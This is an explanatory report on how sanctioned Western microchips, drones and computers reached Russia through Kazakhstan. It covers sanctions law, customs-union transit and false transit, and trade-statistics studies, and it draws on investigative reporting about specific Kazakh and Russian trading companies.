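# Kazakhstan as a route for sanctioned chips and electronics into Russia

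## Why sanctioned electronics could reach Russia through Kazakhstan

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, traders have moved Western microchips, computers and other electronics into Russia through Kazakhstan and other countries. The United States, the European Union and their allies forbid the sale of these goods to Russia. Kazakhstan imposes no such sanctions, and it shares a customs union and a long land border with Russia. Its recorded exports of electronics to Russia were almost zero before the war and have since reached many millions of dollars.

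The trade matters because Russia makes few advanced chips and its armed forces use many. Carl Schreck, an investigative editor at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, wrote in mid-2023 for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, that Russian weapons and the Iranian drones Russia flies were full of parts from makers such as Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) links such goods to the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 attack helicopter. Many of these chips are hard to stop because they are ordinary commercial parts, for which a trader can name a plausible civilian buyer.

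### What Western law forbids

The EU has restricted trade with Russia since the annexation of Crimea in 2014. At first it banned only sales to the Russian military. In February 2022 it extended the ban to civilian buyers, with very few exceptions (European Commission, 2023).

The ban covers "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. EU law counts an item as dual-use only if it is on the EU's general export-control list, which describes goods by technical performance, so a cheap, slow chip may fall below the threshold. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), the main EU law on trade with Russia, therefore has a second ban, on goods that "might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement". This covers far more of the ordinary electronics, computers and telecoms equipment. Both bans apply to direct and indirect sales,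 and to goods made inside or outside the EU. There are some exceptions. For example, national authorities may license personal computers and phones for private users.

EU rules bind EU people and companies, while US export rules apply to the goods themselves. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023), anyone who exports a high-priority item to Russia, re-exports it there after importing it from another country, or transfers it within Russia needs a US licence. A Kazakh company can therefore break US law by selling American chips to Russia without a licence, even if it has never dealt with an American. For the most sensitive electronics, the rules also cover some foreign-made goods, such as chips made in Asia with American technology.

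The coalition that coordinates export controls on Russia has 39 members, according to *Exporting Commercial Goods*, joint guidance from five English-speaking states that is available from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. Neither Kazakhstan nor China is a member.

### The common high-priority list

The bans cover thousands of products, far too many for customs officers to watch equally closely. So from 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a short list of what Russia most needs for its weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 entries, each a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) explains the reasoning behind each of the list's tiers.

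| Tier | Codes | Reason for inclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Critical to precision-guided weapons; no Russian production; few makers worldwide | 8542.31, processors and controllers |
| 2 | 5 | Russia may make some, but prefers to buy from the West | 8517.62, routers and similar equipment |
| 3.A | 16 | More electronics from Russian weapons, with a wider range of suppliers | 8471.50, processing units of computers |
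| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other weapon parts | 8482.10, ball bearings |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | 8486.20, machines for making chips |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | 8457.10, machining centres |

A customs code can be evidence that someone shipped a processor, but it doesn't show what kind. Code 8542.31 covers both the controller in a washing machine and the processor in a missile. BIS notes that the 50 codes cover goods ranging from EAR99, its least restricted class, to 3A090, the US class for the most advanced AI chips.

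The list began as advice to exporters, banks and foreign customs services, and it added no new ban because the goods on it were already under sanctions. By August 2024 the UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) was available in Russian, Turkish, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin, which suggests which countries the UK government was worried about. The EU later tied legal duties to the list.

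### Secondary sanctions

Western officials have no power to search warehouses in Kazakhstan, but they can threaten those who handle the trade with secondary sanctions. Ordinary sanctions bind the citizens and companies of the state that imposes them. Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned country or party, even where their own law allows the deal.

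The most feared secondary sanctions are those on banks. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, penalize foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. OFAC can freeze a bank's assets or cut off its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which foreign banks move dollars. Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) quotes Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen as explaining that Russia had moved trade and payments "through third countries to evade sanctions". Most banks would lose far more from either penalty than they could earn in fees on any chip payment. The Treasury repeated the threat under the next administration when it sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October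 2025, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Designates Rosneft and Lukoil in Significant Expansion of Sanctions*.

The EU has traditionally been wary of applying its sanctions beyond its own jurisdiction, but it now has tools with much the same effect. It can freeze the assets of foreign firms that help others evade its sanctions, and it regularly adds names to its list. The Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026) announced measures in October 2026 against three people and nine entities for bringing sanctioned goods into Russia and for evading energy and financial sanctions. In November 2026, the Council also delisted one organisation that had changed its conduct and promised not to trade sensitive goods with Russia, lifting the export restrictions on it, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026).

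The EU can also take the heavier step of banning certain exports to a whole country. It created its "anti-circumvention tool" for this in 2023 and first used it in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan's neighbour and fellow member of the customs union. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) cites Kyrgyzstan's "systematic and persistent failure" to stop the re-export of certain machine tools and telecoms equipment. EU firms may no longer sell those goods to Kyrgyzstan, even to honest buyers. The law firm Kinstellar points out that the decision rests on trade data for high-priority goods, and that the EU could in principle apply the same test to other countries.

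Such threats can work on a state that has never adopted the sanctions. In August 2026, the Kyrgyz authorities moved to liquidate 19 more companies, while large banks closed the accounts of dozens of clients they thought too risky (Ismailov, 2026, *Kyrgyzstan Sanctions Risks Reshape Business*). In Kazakhstan, the local subsidiaries of the Russian banks Sberbank and Alfa Bank changed owners after the invasion.

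### One customs border outside, none inside

The Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) joins Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in a single customs territory. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan launched the customs union in 2010. The International Trade Administration's *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters, dates the end of the internal borders to 2011. Goods from outside face a common tariff and clear customs once, in whichever member state they enter, then move freely. *Kazakhstan*, a 2023 note by the law firm Baker McKenzie for the European business association EUROBAK, adds that a product permit from one member state is automatically valid in the others.

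Kazakhstan and Russia belong to a customs union, which is designed to let goods move freely between its members. Kazakhstan's airports and its border with China are therefore, in effect, entrances to the Russian market, including for sanctioned electronics. The members share a customs border but have no common policy on Western sanctions.

### A box of chips, step by step

Suppose a distributor in Germany sells a box of microcontrollers, customs code 8542.31, to a trading company in Almaty and sends it by air. German customs sees the shipment first, with an export declaration that lists the code, value, buyer and destination, Kazakhstan. EU law allows a sale to Kazakhstan but forbids an indirect sale to Russia, so whether the shipment is legal depends on where the box is really going and what the distributor knew or should have found out.

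EU rules on resale to Russia were loose when the trade took off and are much tighter now. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) explains that, since March 2024, new contracts for high-priority goods with buyers in most non-EU countries must forbid resale to Russia and include remedies such as cancellation or a financial penalty. Eleven partner countries are exempt, but Kazakhstan is not one of them. Sellers must also investigate their buyers. The European Commission's *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025) suggests looking for companies founded after the sanctions began, addresses shared with many other companies, and sudden surges in orders from countries with no known market for the product. If the chips later turn up in Russia, the German authorities may treat careless checks as a sanctions breach in themselves.

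If the shipment starts in Shenzhen instead, it goes through Chinese customs, and China does not apply Western sanctions. EU law applies only indirectly, when an EU company owns or controls the seller and must ensure that it makes the same checks. US law may still apply if the chips are American or fall under the rules for foreign-made goods, but no American official sees the shipment. The US government would have to learn of the sale afterwards and then put the seller on a sanctions list.

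When the chips arrive in Almaty, Kazakh customs checks the declaration and collects any duty under the common tariff of the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU). Customs officers apply EAEU and Kazakh law, and the import is normal under both. Once cleared, the chips can go anywhere in the union, including Russia.

The company in Almaty then sells the box to a buyer in Moscow, and this sale is the re-export. A truck carries the chips over the border without customs clearance on either side. The haulier and the banks that handle the payment still see the deal, as do the tax authorities, because value-added tax is due in Russia. Kazakhstan's statisticians may also count it as an export. Kazakh law did little to prevent such a sale in 2022, though the government has since added controls. US law forbids the sale without a licence. EU law does not bind the Kazakh company, but a contract signed under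 the newer rules does, and the EU can put the company on a sanctions list. All these penalties come after the sale, and the contract clause is only useful if the distributor in Germany finds out about the shipment, which is harder without customs posts on the border.

### Transit and false transit

In the case just described, a Kazakh company buys the chips, imports them and resells them. Goods in transit, by contrast, cross a country on the way to another without being sold there. A Chinese seller might send chips by road across Kazakhstan to a buyer in Moscow. Kazakh customs officers see the shipment at the Chinese border, which is the union's outer border, but it clears customs in Russia. Kazakhstan's trade figures should show neither an import nor an export, and there is no Kazakh trading company to investigate or punish. A European seller could not use this route openly, because papers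 naming a Russian buyer would be proof of an offence.

Goods can also cross Russia on the way to Kazakhstan, and this is the obvious route for a truck from the EU. It let traders use false transit, a simpler method than re-export, in which they declare goods as bound for or through one country but deliver them in another. The papers list Almaty as the destination, but the driver unloads in Russia. If the truck comes from Germany, German customs records an export to Kazakhstan, while Kazakh customs records nothing because the goods never arrive. No Kazakh control, however strict, can catch this, and the only trace in the trade figures may be a gap between the exports Europe records and the imports Kazakhstan records.

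Several people in the Central Asian re-export business told Schreck's colleagues that Western goods ordered by Kazakh and Kyrgyz buyers were diverted to Russian clients on the way, so goods with a Kazakh buyer on the documents may never have entered Kazakhstan. These accounts are good evidence of the practice but don't show its scale. The reporters also found a case in which a Latvian firm shipped sanctioned technology on behalf of a Kazakh company with links to a Russian supplier.

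The EU responded in 2023 by banning the transit of dual-use goods from the EU through Russia in its tenth package of sanctions. It extended the ban to advanced technology in the eleventh package and to some industrial goods in the twelfth, according to the European Commission's *Transit of Listed Goods via Russia* (2023). Exporters may still fly these goods to Kazakhstan or send them through other countries. Many less sensitive goods may still cross Russia if the exporter can show that nobody there will buy, process or use them. The bans remove the easiest excuse for having chips on a Russian road, but they depend on an honest description of the cargo and do not cover goods shipped from China.

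### Kazakhstan's room for manoeuvre

The border between Kazakhstan and Russia is about 7,600 kilometres long, the longest continuous land border in the world, and the EAEU treaty rules out customs clearance along it. Kazakhstan would have to break with the union to restore full checks, and its economy depends heavily on Russia. EUROBAK put Russia's share of Kazakhstan's non-oil exports at up to 40% in 2023. Oil exports are more exposed, because up to 80% of Kazakhstan's crude leaves through the Caspian pipeline, which crosses southern Russia to the Black Sea and which Moscow could interrupt.

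Western governments can also put pressure on Kazakhstan through the banks. Schreck's 2023 article for CEPA quotes Timur Suleimenov, then a senior aide to Kazakhstan's president, as saying, "The last thing we want is secondary sanctions." The controls Kazakhstan has introduced since then rely mostly on permits and electronic documents for selected goods, which it can require without restoring customs posts on the Russian border.

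## What the trade statistics show

Kazakhstan's official statistics record $245,000 of microchip exports to Russia in 2021 and $18 million in 2022. Over the same period, its chip imports rose from $35 million to just over $75 million, after several years of moderate growth. Drones were too rare in 2021 to appear in the statistics, but in 2022 Kazakhstan imported nearly $5 million worth, almost all from China, and exported $1.23 million worth to Russia. Reporters from IStories, a Russian outlet, collected these figures for *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023), an investigation by OCCRP, an international network of journalists.

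The trade in computers is much larger. According to OEC, a website that compiles international trade data, Kazakhstan imported $960 million of computers in 2022, and its computer exports to Russia rose by $265 million that year. The Odessa Journal, a Ukrainian news site, reports exports of a similar scale, at $296 million in 2022, up from $127,000 in 2021. These totals cover all computers, so they don't distinguish servers containing AI chips from office laptops.

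The Odessa Journal also reports that exports of electronics and mobile phones exceeded $575 million in the first ten months of 2022, compared with $30–35 million the year before. It doesn't give the customs codes for this total or say whether it includes the computers, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### How many of the new chips went to Russia

Kazakhstan's chip exports to Russia grew about 73-fold in a year, to $18 million, but they account for less than half of the rise in its chip imports. Imports rose by about $40 million, so even if traders had imported every one of the exported chips that same year, those chips would explain at most 45% of the rise. The real share is probably lower because the export price includes the trader's mark-up. If traders added 50%, for example, they paid $12 million for the chips they sold to Russia, which is 30% of the rise.

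That leaves at least $22 million to explain. Some of it went to other countries. According to the OEC, chip exports to Czechia grew by $4.56 million and those to Belarus by $647,000. Belarus is also under sanctions and belongs to the same customs union, so some of those chips may have ended up in Russia too. Kazakh factories, telecoms companies and repair shops also use chips, and may have paid more for them. Traders may have been holding stock to sell in 2023. They may also have sold chips to Russia without reporting it, which is easier where there are no customs posts, or shipped them inside finished devices recorded under another code. Annual totals are not detailed enough to separate the innocent explanations from the suspicious ones.

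Russia was also the largest recorded source of Kazakhstan's chip imports in 2022, at $12.6 million, ahead of Vietnam and South Korea. By value, Kazakhstan sent Russia only about $6 million more in chips than it received. Russian distributors may simply have kept supplying Kazakh customers from their stocks, and the chips Russia sent may have been quite different from those it received. But the $18 million is a gross figure, so not all of it was a net gain for Russia.

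The 73-fold growth in chip exports mostly reflects how little Kazakhstan exported in 2021. If it had sold Russia $2.45 million of chips that year, still a small sum, the same $18 million would have been a sevenfold rise. According to press figures, computer exports grew more than 2,000-fold, and drone exports have no growth rate because they started from zero. The change in dollars is a better guide, and by that measure the computer trade grew about fifteen times as much as the chip trade. The small starting figure does show that Kazakhstan had almost no chip trade with Russia before the war, so nearly all of the $18 million was new business.

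### Goods that left Europe and never arrived

Economists estimate the scale of false transit using mirror statistics, which are two countries' separate records of the same trade. The main study is *The Eurasian Roundabout* by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, which the *European Economic Review* published in 2026. A December 2024 draft, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, describes the method and results in detail. It covers EU and British exports by product from January 2017 to December 2023, and groups Kazakhstan with Armenia and Kyrgyzstan.

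A simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. Kazakhstan's economy might have been growing anyway, or world demand for a product might have changed. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore make three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, the three countries against the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(exports of product *p* to country *i* in month *t*) = β × (after sanctions × sanctioned product × country group) + fixed effects

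The fixed effects remove whatever is constant for a product in a given country, whatever affects that product worldwide in a given month, and whatever affects all of a country's imports in that month. β measures the extra change in sanctioned goods that remains. European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25–45% more than exports of other goods. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose by an extra 1.2 log points, to about 3.3 times what the trend in other goods would predict. The two kinds of goods had moved together before March 2022, and the new routes took two to four months to appear.

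The mirror test compares what European countries recorded sending with what the three countries recorded receiving. Such records never match exactly, because import values include freight and insurance and because goods take time to travel. But those causes existed before the war too, and the two sets of records were close from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, over $2 billion of goods recorded as exports did not appear in the import records. For one type of vehicle part, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had previously recorded receiving 89–110% of what Europe reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%.

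Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50–60% of the extra trade in sanctioned goods may have disappeared in this way. They found a gap about a tenth the size for neutral countries just outside the customs union, where goods bound for those countries have to cross a customs border to leave the union. They found no such change in Europe's trade with India, a major partner of Russia that has no land border with the union. False transit probably caused most of the gap. A gap could also arise innocently if Kazakh buyers cleared goods through customs in Russia and then brought them home, because Kazakhstan might not record them as European imports. But this practice would have had to spread suddenly in 2022, and especially among sanctioned goods.

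The ratio fell in all three countries, including Kazakhstan, but the main estimates pool them, so the 50–60% figure is not an estimate for Kazakhstan alone. It also excludes goods from China, which supplied $672 million of Kazakhstan's $960 million of computer imports in 2022. China's exports of dual-use goods to the three countries grew faster than its other exports there, but those goods can reach Kazakhstan without crossing Russia, which leaves less opportunity for false transit.

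The three countries' exports to Russia grew less in quantity than in dollar value. According to the draft, the average price per unit rose by about 70%, partly because middlemen charged more and partly because the mix of goods changed.

A gap in mirror statistics can show that goods went missing, but not where. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025), which uses satellite radar to estimate trade at Russian ports, notes that partner countries' records never name a Russian port and that China doesn't report how goods travel. A newer working paper, *Red Flags at the Border* (Chupilkin, Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov, 2026), uses machine learning to detect sanctions evasion.

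### Whether the trade fell after 2022

European officials have reported a fall in the most sensitive trade since 2023, when Kazakhstan began to introduce its controls. In November 2023 David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, said in Astana that Kazakhstan had significantly reduced its exports of dual-use goods to Russia while exports of other goods had grown, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU sanctions envoy*. In June 2024 he described "a progressive decline" in the import and re-export of high-priority goods since April 2023, according to The Astana Times' *EU Sanctions Envoy Hails Kazakhstan’s Efforts in Reducing Re-exports to Russia*. His account deserves some weight because the EU has detailed trade data, but he was also trying to keep Kazakhstan cooperating, and neither report includes a figure for the decline.

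The figures O'Sullivan gave are hard to reconcile. In Orda's *Europe Again Reminded Kazakhstan About Sanctions*, the envoy puts Kazakhstan's trade in high-priority goods, which then covered 45 customs codes, at €200 million a year. In June 2024 he said such goods were typically about 1% of total trade. For Kazakhstan, whose total trade was $139.8 billion in 2023, that would be about $1.4 billion, more than six times the earlier figure. O'Sullivan may have meant different things on the two occasions, and neither number is a reliable baseline for measuring a fall.

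The economists' data agree with the envoy's account, at least for 2023. The extra growth in Europe's exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries began to shrink in March 2023, just after the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Missing trade in dual-use goods also declined compared with other goods. But the extra growth shrank gradually, and at the end of 2023 exports of sanctioned goods were still clearly above their earlier trend. Chupilkin and colleagues think the transit ban and the growing threat of secondary sanctions both contributed to the decline. They also found much less rerouting of goods that traders usually buy with a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay the seller), which is consistent with banks checking their customers more closely.

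Kazakhstan's exports of semiconductor devices to Russia kept growing, rising by $6.87 million from 2022 to 2023, according to OEC. This customs category is separate from microchips. It includes diodes and transistors, several types of which are on the high-priority list, but also solar cells. The increase is therefore weak evidence of more military supply, though it suggests that not all electronics exports fell.

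The 2024 figures cover a still broader range of goods. Trading Economics' *Kazakhstan Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Russia* gives a total of $637 million, based on UN data. Much of that is ordinary equipment, such as transformers ($80 million), rechargeable batteries ($62 million) and televisions ($43 million), and the total excludes computers. Phones and network equipment account for $42.6 million. If phones made up much of the $575 million reported for 2022, phone exports had fallen sharply by 2024, but confirming this would require a breakdown of the 2022 figure.

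Kazakhstan's total exports to Russia fell by 14.8% to $8.14 billion in 2025, according to preliminary official data in TASS's *Kazakhstan’s imports from Russia up 3.5%, exports down 14.8% in 2025*. Electrical and electronic equipment made up less than 7% of the total in 2024, so the fall does not show whether chip exports rose or fell. A study by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies in Washington suggests that part of the sensitive trade grew in 2025. The Odessa Journal says the study found a significant increase in high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* is more cautious, quoting the study as saying that "some" of these goods increased. Both articles mention capacitors, transceivers, ball bearings and machine tools, but neither reports on Kazakhstan separately from its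 neighbours.

Trade in high-priority goods probably declined up to mid-2024, since the envoy's account and the trade data both indicate a decline. No published series shows how steep it was, and the 2025 reports make it doubtful that the decline continued for every product on the list. Full-year figures for 2026 will not exist until 2027.

### Kazakhstan and the other routes

Kazakhstan is a small route compared with China. Russia imported $617 million of chips in 2023, according to OEC, and Kazakhstan's $18 million from 2022 would be about 3% of that. FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* puts Russia's 2023 imports of all high-priority goods at $12.5 billion, only 2% below the pre-war level. Mainland China accounted for 56.3% of them, or about $7 billion. If O'Sullivan's figure of €200 million was right, and all of it was exported to Russia, Kazakhstan's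 share of Russia's total would have been less than 2%.

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), the working paper behind the FREE brief, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, names mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as the main routes. It places Kazakhstan in a second group, with Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, where trade has also surged. Kazakhstan's growth in 2022 was modest for that group. An earlier version of the mirror study, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), found that European exports of all goods to Kazakhstan rose by about 50%, while those to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan at least doubled.

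These comparisons probably understate Kazakhstan's role. Russia stopped publishing its trade statistics after the invasion, and the customs records that researchers use instead mostly cover imports from outside the customs union. Goods lost in transit are also missing from Kazakhstan's figures. In *Trade Redirection and Circumvention Evaluation Ranking (TRACER)*, Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026) try to get around such gaps by combining official data from Russia's trading partners with figures from Russia's central bank.

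A small route can also matter for particular goods. The extra trade through Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan replaced less than 10% of the sanctioned goods that Europe had stopped selling directly to Russia. But it replaced over half for more than 450 product lines, and for laptops it exceeded the entire drop in direct sales. Chips are small, and even important ones can be cheap. If a missile maker pays $10 for a controller, $18 million buys 1.8 million of them.

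A fall in Kazakhstan's figures may not mean that Russia is getting less, because a trader who finds Almaty difficult can buy through Tashkent or directly from Shenzhen. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) found that after the war began, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export military goods to Russia. A researcher would need to find a drop in Russia's total imports to show that Kazakhstan's controls had reduced Russia's supply rather than moved it. In 2023, when Kazakhstan's high-priority trade was reportedly falling, Russia's total was almost back to its pre-war level.

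### Whose chips, and for whom

National totals also don't show a chip's brand, and the country that ships it is a poor guide to who made it. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, which breaks down imports by manufacturer, found that four American companies, Intel, Analog Devices, AMD and Texas Instruments, accounted for 60.6% of Russia's imports in the top tier of the high-priority list in 2022 and 40.5% in 2023. Chips from Chinese companies made up less than 10%, even as a growing share of the goods arrived from China. Chips that Kazakhstan imports from China may therefore be American brands.

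The totals also do not show whether a particular shipment broke any rule. The economists count a customs code as sanctioned if EU sanctions cover any of the goods in it, which gave 2,182 sanctioned codes in December 2022. Some of those goods were still legal to sell, for instance because they were below a price threshold or an older contract was still running. Kazakhstan's figures for 2022 also include January and most of February, before the main sanctions existed.

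The trade statistics also don't identify the buyers. The $18 million covers every recorded chip sale from Kazakhstan to Russia, civilian or military. To tell them apart, investigators need the records of individual shipments and the companies that handled them.

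## What customs records and company investigations show

Journalists have traced drones and electronics from Kazakh companies to named buyers in Russia. They worked mainly from customs records, which usually list the sender, the recipient and the goods. They obtained these records through leaks or from commercial data firms. The records omit an unknown part of the trade within the customs union, and they end with the first Russian buyer. To trace the goods further, reporters had to use company registers, public contracts and private sales records.

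### New Kazakh companies, old Russian sellers

OCCRP and IStories, whose investigation produced the 2022 chip and drone totals, also identified some of the traders. Nebesnaya Mekhanika ("Sky Mechanics") is a Moscow company that sells drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI. According to Russian customs data, in 2022 it imported more than 500 drones from Aspan Arba ("Sky Chariot"), a Kazakh company registered that April. Both companies list Ilya Golberg as their owner, and Aspan Arba's director used to co-own the Moscow firm.

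Aspan Arba held Kazakh licences to import over 18,000 drones from DJI's Dutch subsidiary for $45 million. That is about nine times the value of all the drones Kazakhstan recorded importing in 2022, so most of the licensed drones had probably not arrived by the end of the year. At the licences' average price of $2,500 a drone, 500 drones would cost $1.25 million, close to the $1.23 million of drone exports to Russia that Kazakhstan recorded in 2022. One company may therefore account for most of the recorded trade, though prices vary a lot between models.

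Some of Nebesnaya Mekhanika's customers were supplying the war. Its sales records include a $10,800 drone for People's Front, a group that raises money to equip Russian army units, and about $198,000 of drones for three other non-profits that reporters describe as military-oriented. But its largest customer, with $7.5 million in purchases, resells on Ozon, an online marketplace where both soldiers and civilians can shop. Nebesnaya Mekhanika also lists oil firms and the state railway as clients. The reporters didn't trace any drone from Kazakhstan to the front.

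Golberg declined to comment. DJI said it had stopped all shipments to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and had told its distributors to block sales there. It began working with Aspan Arba in May 2022 and did not renew the arrangement in 2023.

The reporters found that in January 2023 Elix-St, a company in Stuttgart, sent 2,598 microchips to Da Group 22, a Kazakh company registered in March 2022. The same month, Da Group 22 sent the same number of microchips to Stek, a Moscow components trader. These were probably the same chips. A couple named Chernet own the German company, and the owner of the Kazakh one, Alexander Chernet, appears to be their son.

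German trade data show that Elix-St sold almost $500,000 of components to Russia and nothing to Kazakhstan from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 and 2023 it sold nothing to Russia and sent hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth to Da Group 22, including parts made by Infineon and Texas Instruments. Most of Stek's sales in 2022 went to Set-1, which makes remote-controlled robots that Russian forces use to clear mines in occupied Ukraine. Set-1 also supplied electronics to Russia's foreign intelligence service and to the FSB, its domestic security service.

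Elix-St's law firm confirmed the sales to Da Group 22 but said Elix-St had been told the parts were for dashcams and had received end-use certificates in some cases. The firm denied that the Chernets' son owned Da Group 22 and produced a Kazakh company record naming another man. That record was out of date, and the current one names Alexander Chernet. The heads of Stek and Set-1 did not reply.

Stek imported $4.2 million of components from Kazakhstan in 2022 and 2023. Another Moscow firm, Prime-Ek, imported $3.1 million from Kazakh suppliers that the reporters could not identify. It sold some of its components to a sister company that supplies Rostec, the state defence conglomerate. The reporters could not reach either firm. Together, Stek and Prime-Ek imported $7.3 million, compared with Kazakhstan's recorded $18 million of chip exports to Russia in 2022. The figures are not directly comparable,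 because the $7.3 million covers part of 2023 and includes diodes and transistors, but they suggest that a handful of buyers took much of the trade.

### Russian suppliers and their Kazakh affiliates

A month later, Schreck, Kasymbekov and colleagues (2023), in *Kyrgyz & Kazakh cos. export sanctioned dual-use goods to Russian firms*, described similar arrangements at four other Kazakh companies. They used customs records from two commercial databases and C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, and compared the goods with a Ukrainian intelligence list of Western parts recovered from Russian weapons.

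Elem Group in Almaty is the clearest case of a supplier exporting to a related company. It was registered on 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion, and one of its founders, Kirill Tulyakov, also co-founded a Russian company, Streloi E-Kommerts. Between January and June 2023, Elem Group sent Streloi at least 300 shipments of electronics, 273 of which contained goods on the US high-priority list. There is thinner evidence of military use. RFE/RL found that Streloi had once supplied LEDs to a subsidiary of a state technology company that had taken part in exhibitions of military hardware.

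Maksat Artykov, a Kazakh lawyer, took over Elem Group in March 2023. He told RFE/RL that he opposed the war and did not believe his company was helping Russia evade sanctions. "You can find those goods we import even in your lamp," he said. That may well be true, because the high-priority list includes many ordinary parts, but it doesn't show who bought the parts Elem Group imported.

Streloi was not under Western sanctions when RFE/RL published its report. A year later, in June 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy*, which announced new measures, described Streloi as already under US sanctions. The Treasury was by then also sanctioning HK Nicest, a Hong Kong company that had sold to Streloi. Streloi thus had at least one supplier besides Elem Group, so closing Elem Group would not have cut it off.

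EltexAlatau, another Almaty company, had existed since 2011. On a single day in December 2022 it sent more than 100 shipments of dual-use electronics to Russia. They included a type of Analog Devices transceiver that Ukrainian forces had found in the gunner's sight of a Russian T-72B3M tank. The records do not include the buyer's name. EltexAlatau shares a shareholder with Eltex, a Russian maker of telecoms equipment, and one of Eltex's official partners lists the Russian Defence Ministry and the FSB as regular clients. A military buyer is therefore plausible, but a phone company might also buy this transceiver. EltexAlatau did not respond to the reporters.

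The third company, Astaris in Astana, appeared within two months of the invasion. From May to September 2022 it sent dozens of shipments to a single buyer, Novaya Elektronnaya Kompaniya, in Smolensk, Russia. The goods fell into seven of the nine categories that the United States then treated as high priority. Astaris's owner, Aleksandr Skorobogaty, said he "doesn't send anything to Russia". RFE/RL found no link between the buyer and the Russian defence industry.

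A later investigation, reported by the Odessa Journal, found that a Russian company with the same name as the buyer shares its owners with SMD Baltic, an electronics factory in Latvia that sold it almost half its output before the war. After the EU and the United States imposed sanctions in late 2022, the Russian company arranged supplies through Kazakhstan, Turkey and China, including parts from Intel and Texas Instruments. If this company is the buyer, the Astaris shipments show that it was already buying through Kazakhstan several months earlier.

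Many re-exporters don't dispute that they sell to Russia. Schreck writes in an article for CEPA that Kazakh and Kyrgyz traders insist they are doing nothing illegal. They may be right about local law, but American chips remain subject to US export rules.

### Kazakh only on paper

In two cases, the Kazakh company seems to have handled the paperwork for goods that did not pass through Kazakhstan. The first involves ITC, a large Russian electronics supplier whose clients include makers of navigation systems for Russian warships. In a company presentation, ITC boasts of importing technology from more than two dozen Western companies since the invasion began. Its Russian affiliates founded Kompaniya Elektroniks in Almaty in 2015. RFE/RL found no record of that company exporting to Russia before the war.

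In August 2022 OTK Group, a cargo company in Riga linked to ITC, sent more than 250 shipments to ITC "at the request of" Kompaniya Elektroniks. Customs records list Helsinki as the delivery point and contain no sign that the goods entered Kazakhstan before ITC received them. EU export controls covered 71 of the shipments, seven of which contained high-priority goods such as microchips.

The Kazakh company's listed owner, Aliya Abisheva, said it exports civilian equipment and has all the records customs requires. OTK Group's sole listed shareholder said his firm "cannot send anything to Russia" and hung up. A reporter who visited OTK's registered address found a residential building with no sign of a business. ITC did not respond.

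A Kazakh businessman who uses the same method told RFE/RL that his goods travel from Europe to Russia through Belarus because taking them to Kazakhstan would cost too much. Customs data reviewed by IStories (2024) show that such cargo often leaves the EU through Latvia, Estonia or Finland.

The second case has the best evidence of intent. KBR-Technologies, a Kazakh company founded in mid-2022, ordered machines for making semiconductors and other equipment from Europe. The goods went to a warehouse in Belarus for temporary storage. Journalists working with the Kazakh outlet Vlast obtained a letter in which KBR told the warehouse to send some of the goods directly to Russia. A written instruction is harder to dismiss as an error than customs records, which can be wrong or incomplete.

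Russian customs data suggest that Russian companies with defence contracts obtained about $5.9 million of goods in this way. OCCRP counted $2.5 million from April to August 2023 alone, according to Eurasianet (2024). KBR had a new director and new owners by May 2024, but it kept trading and paid about $130,000 in Kazakh taxes that year. Kazakh customs officers had no cargo to inspect, but the company did report income to the tax service.

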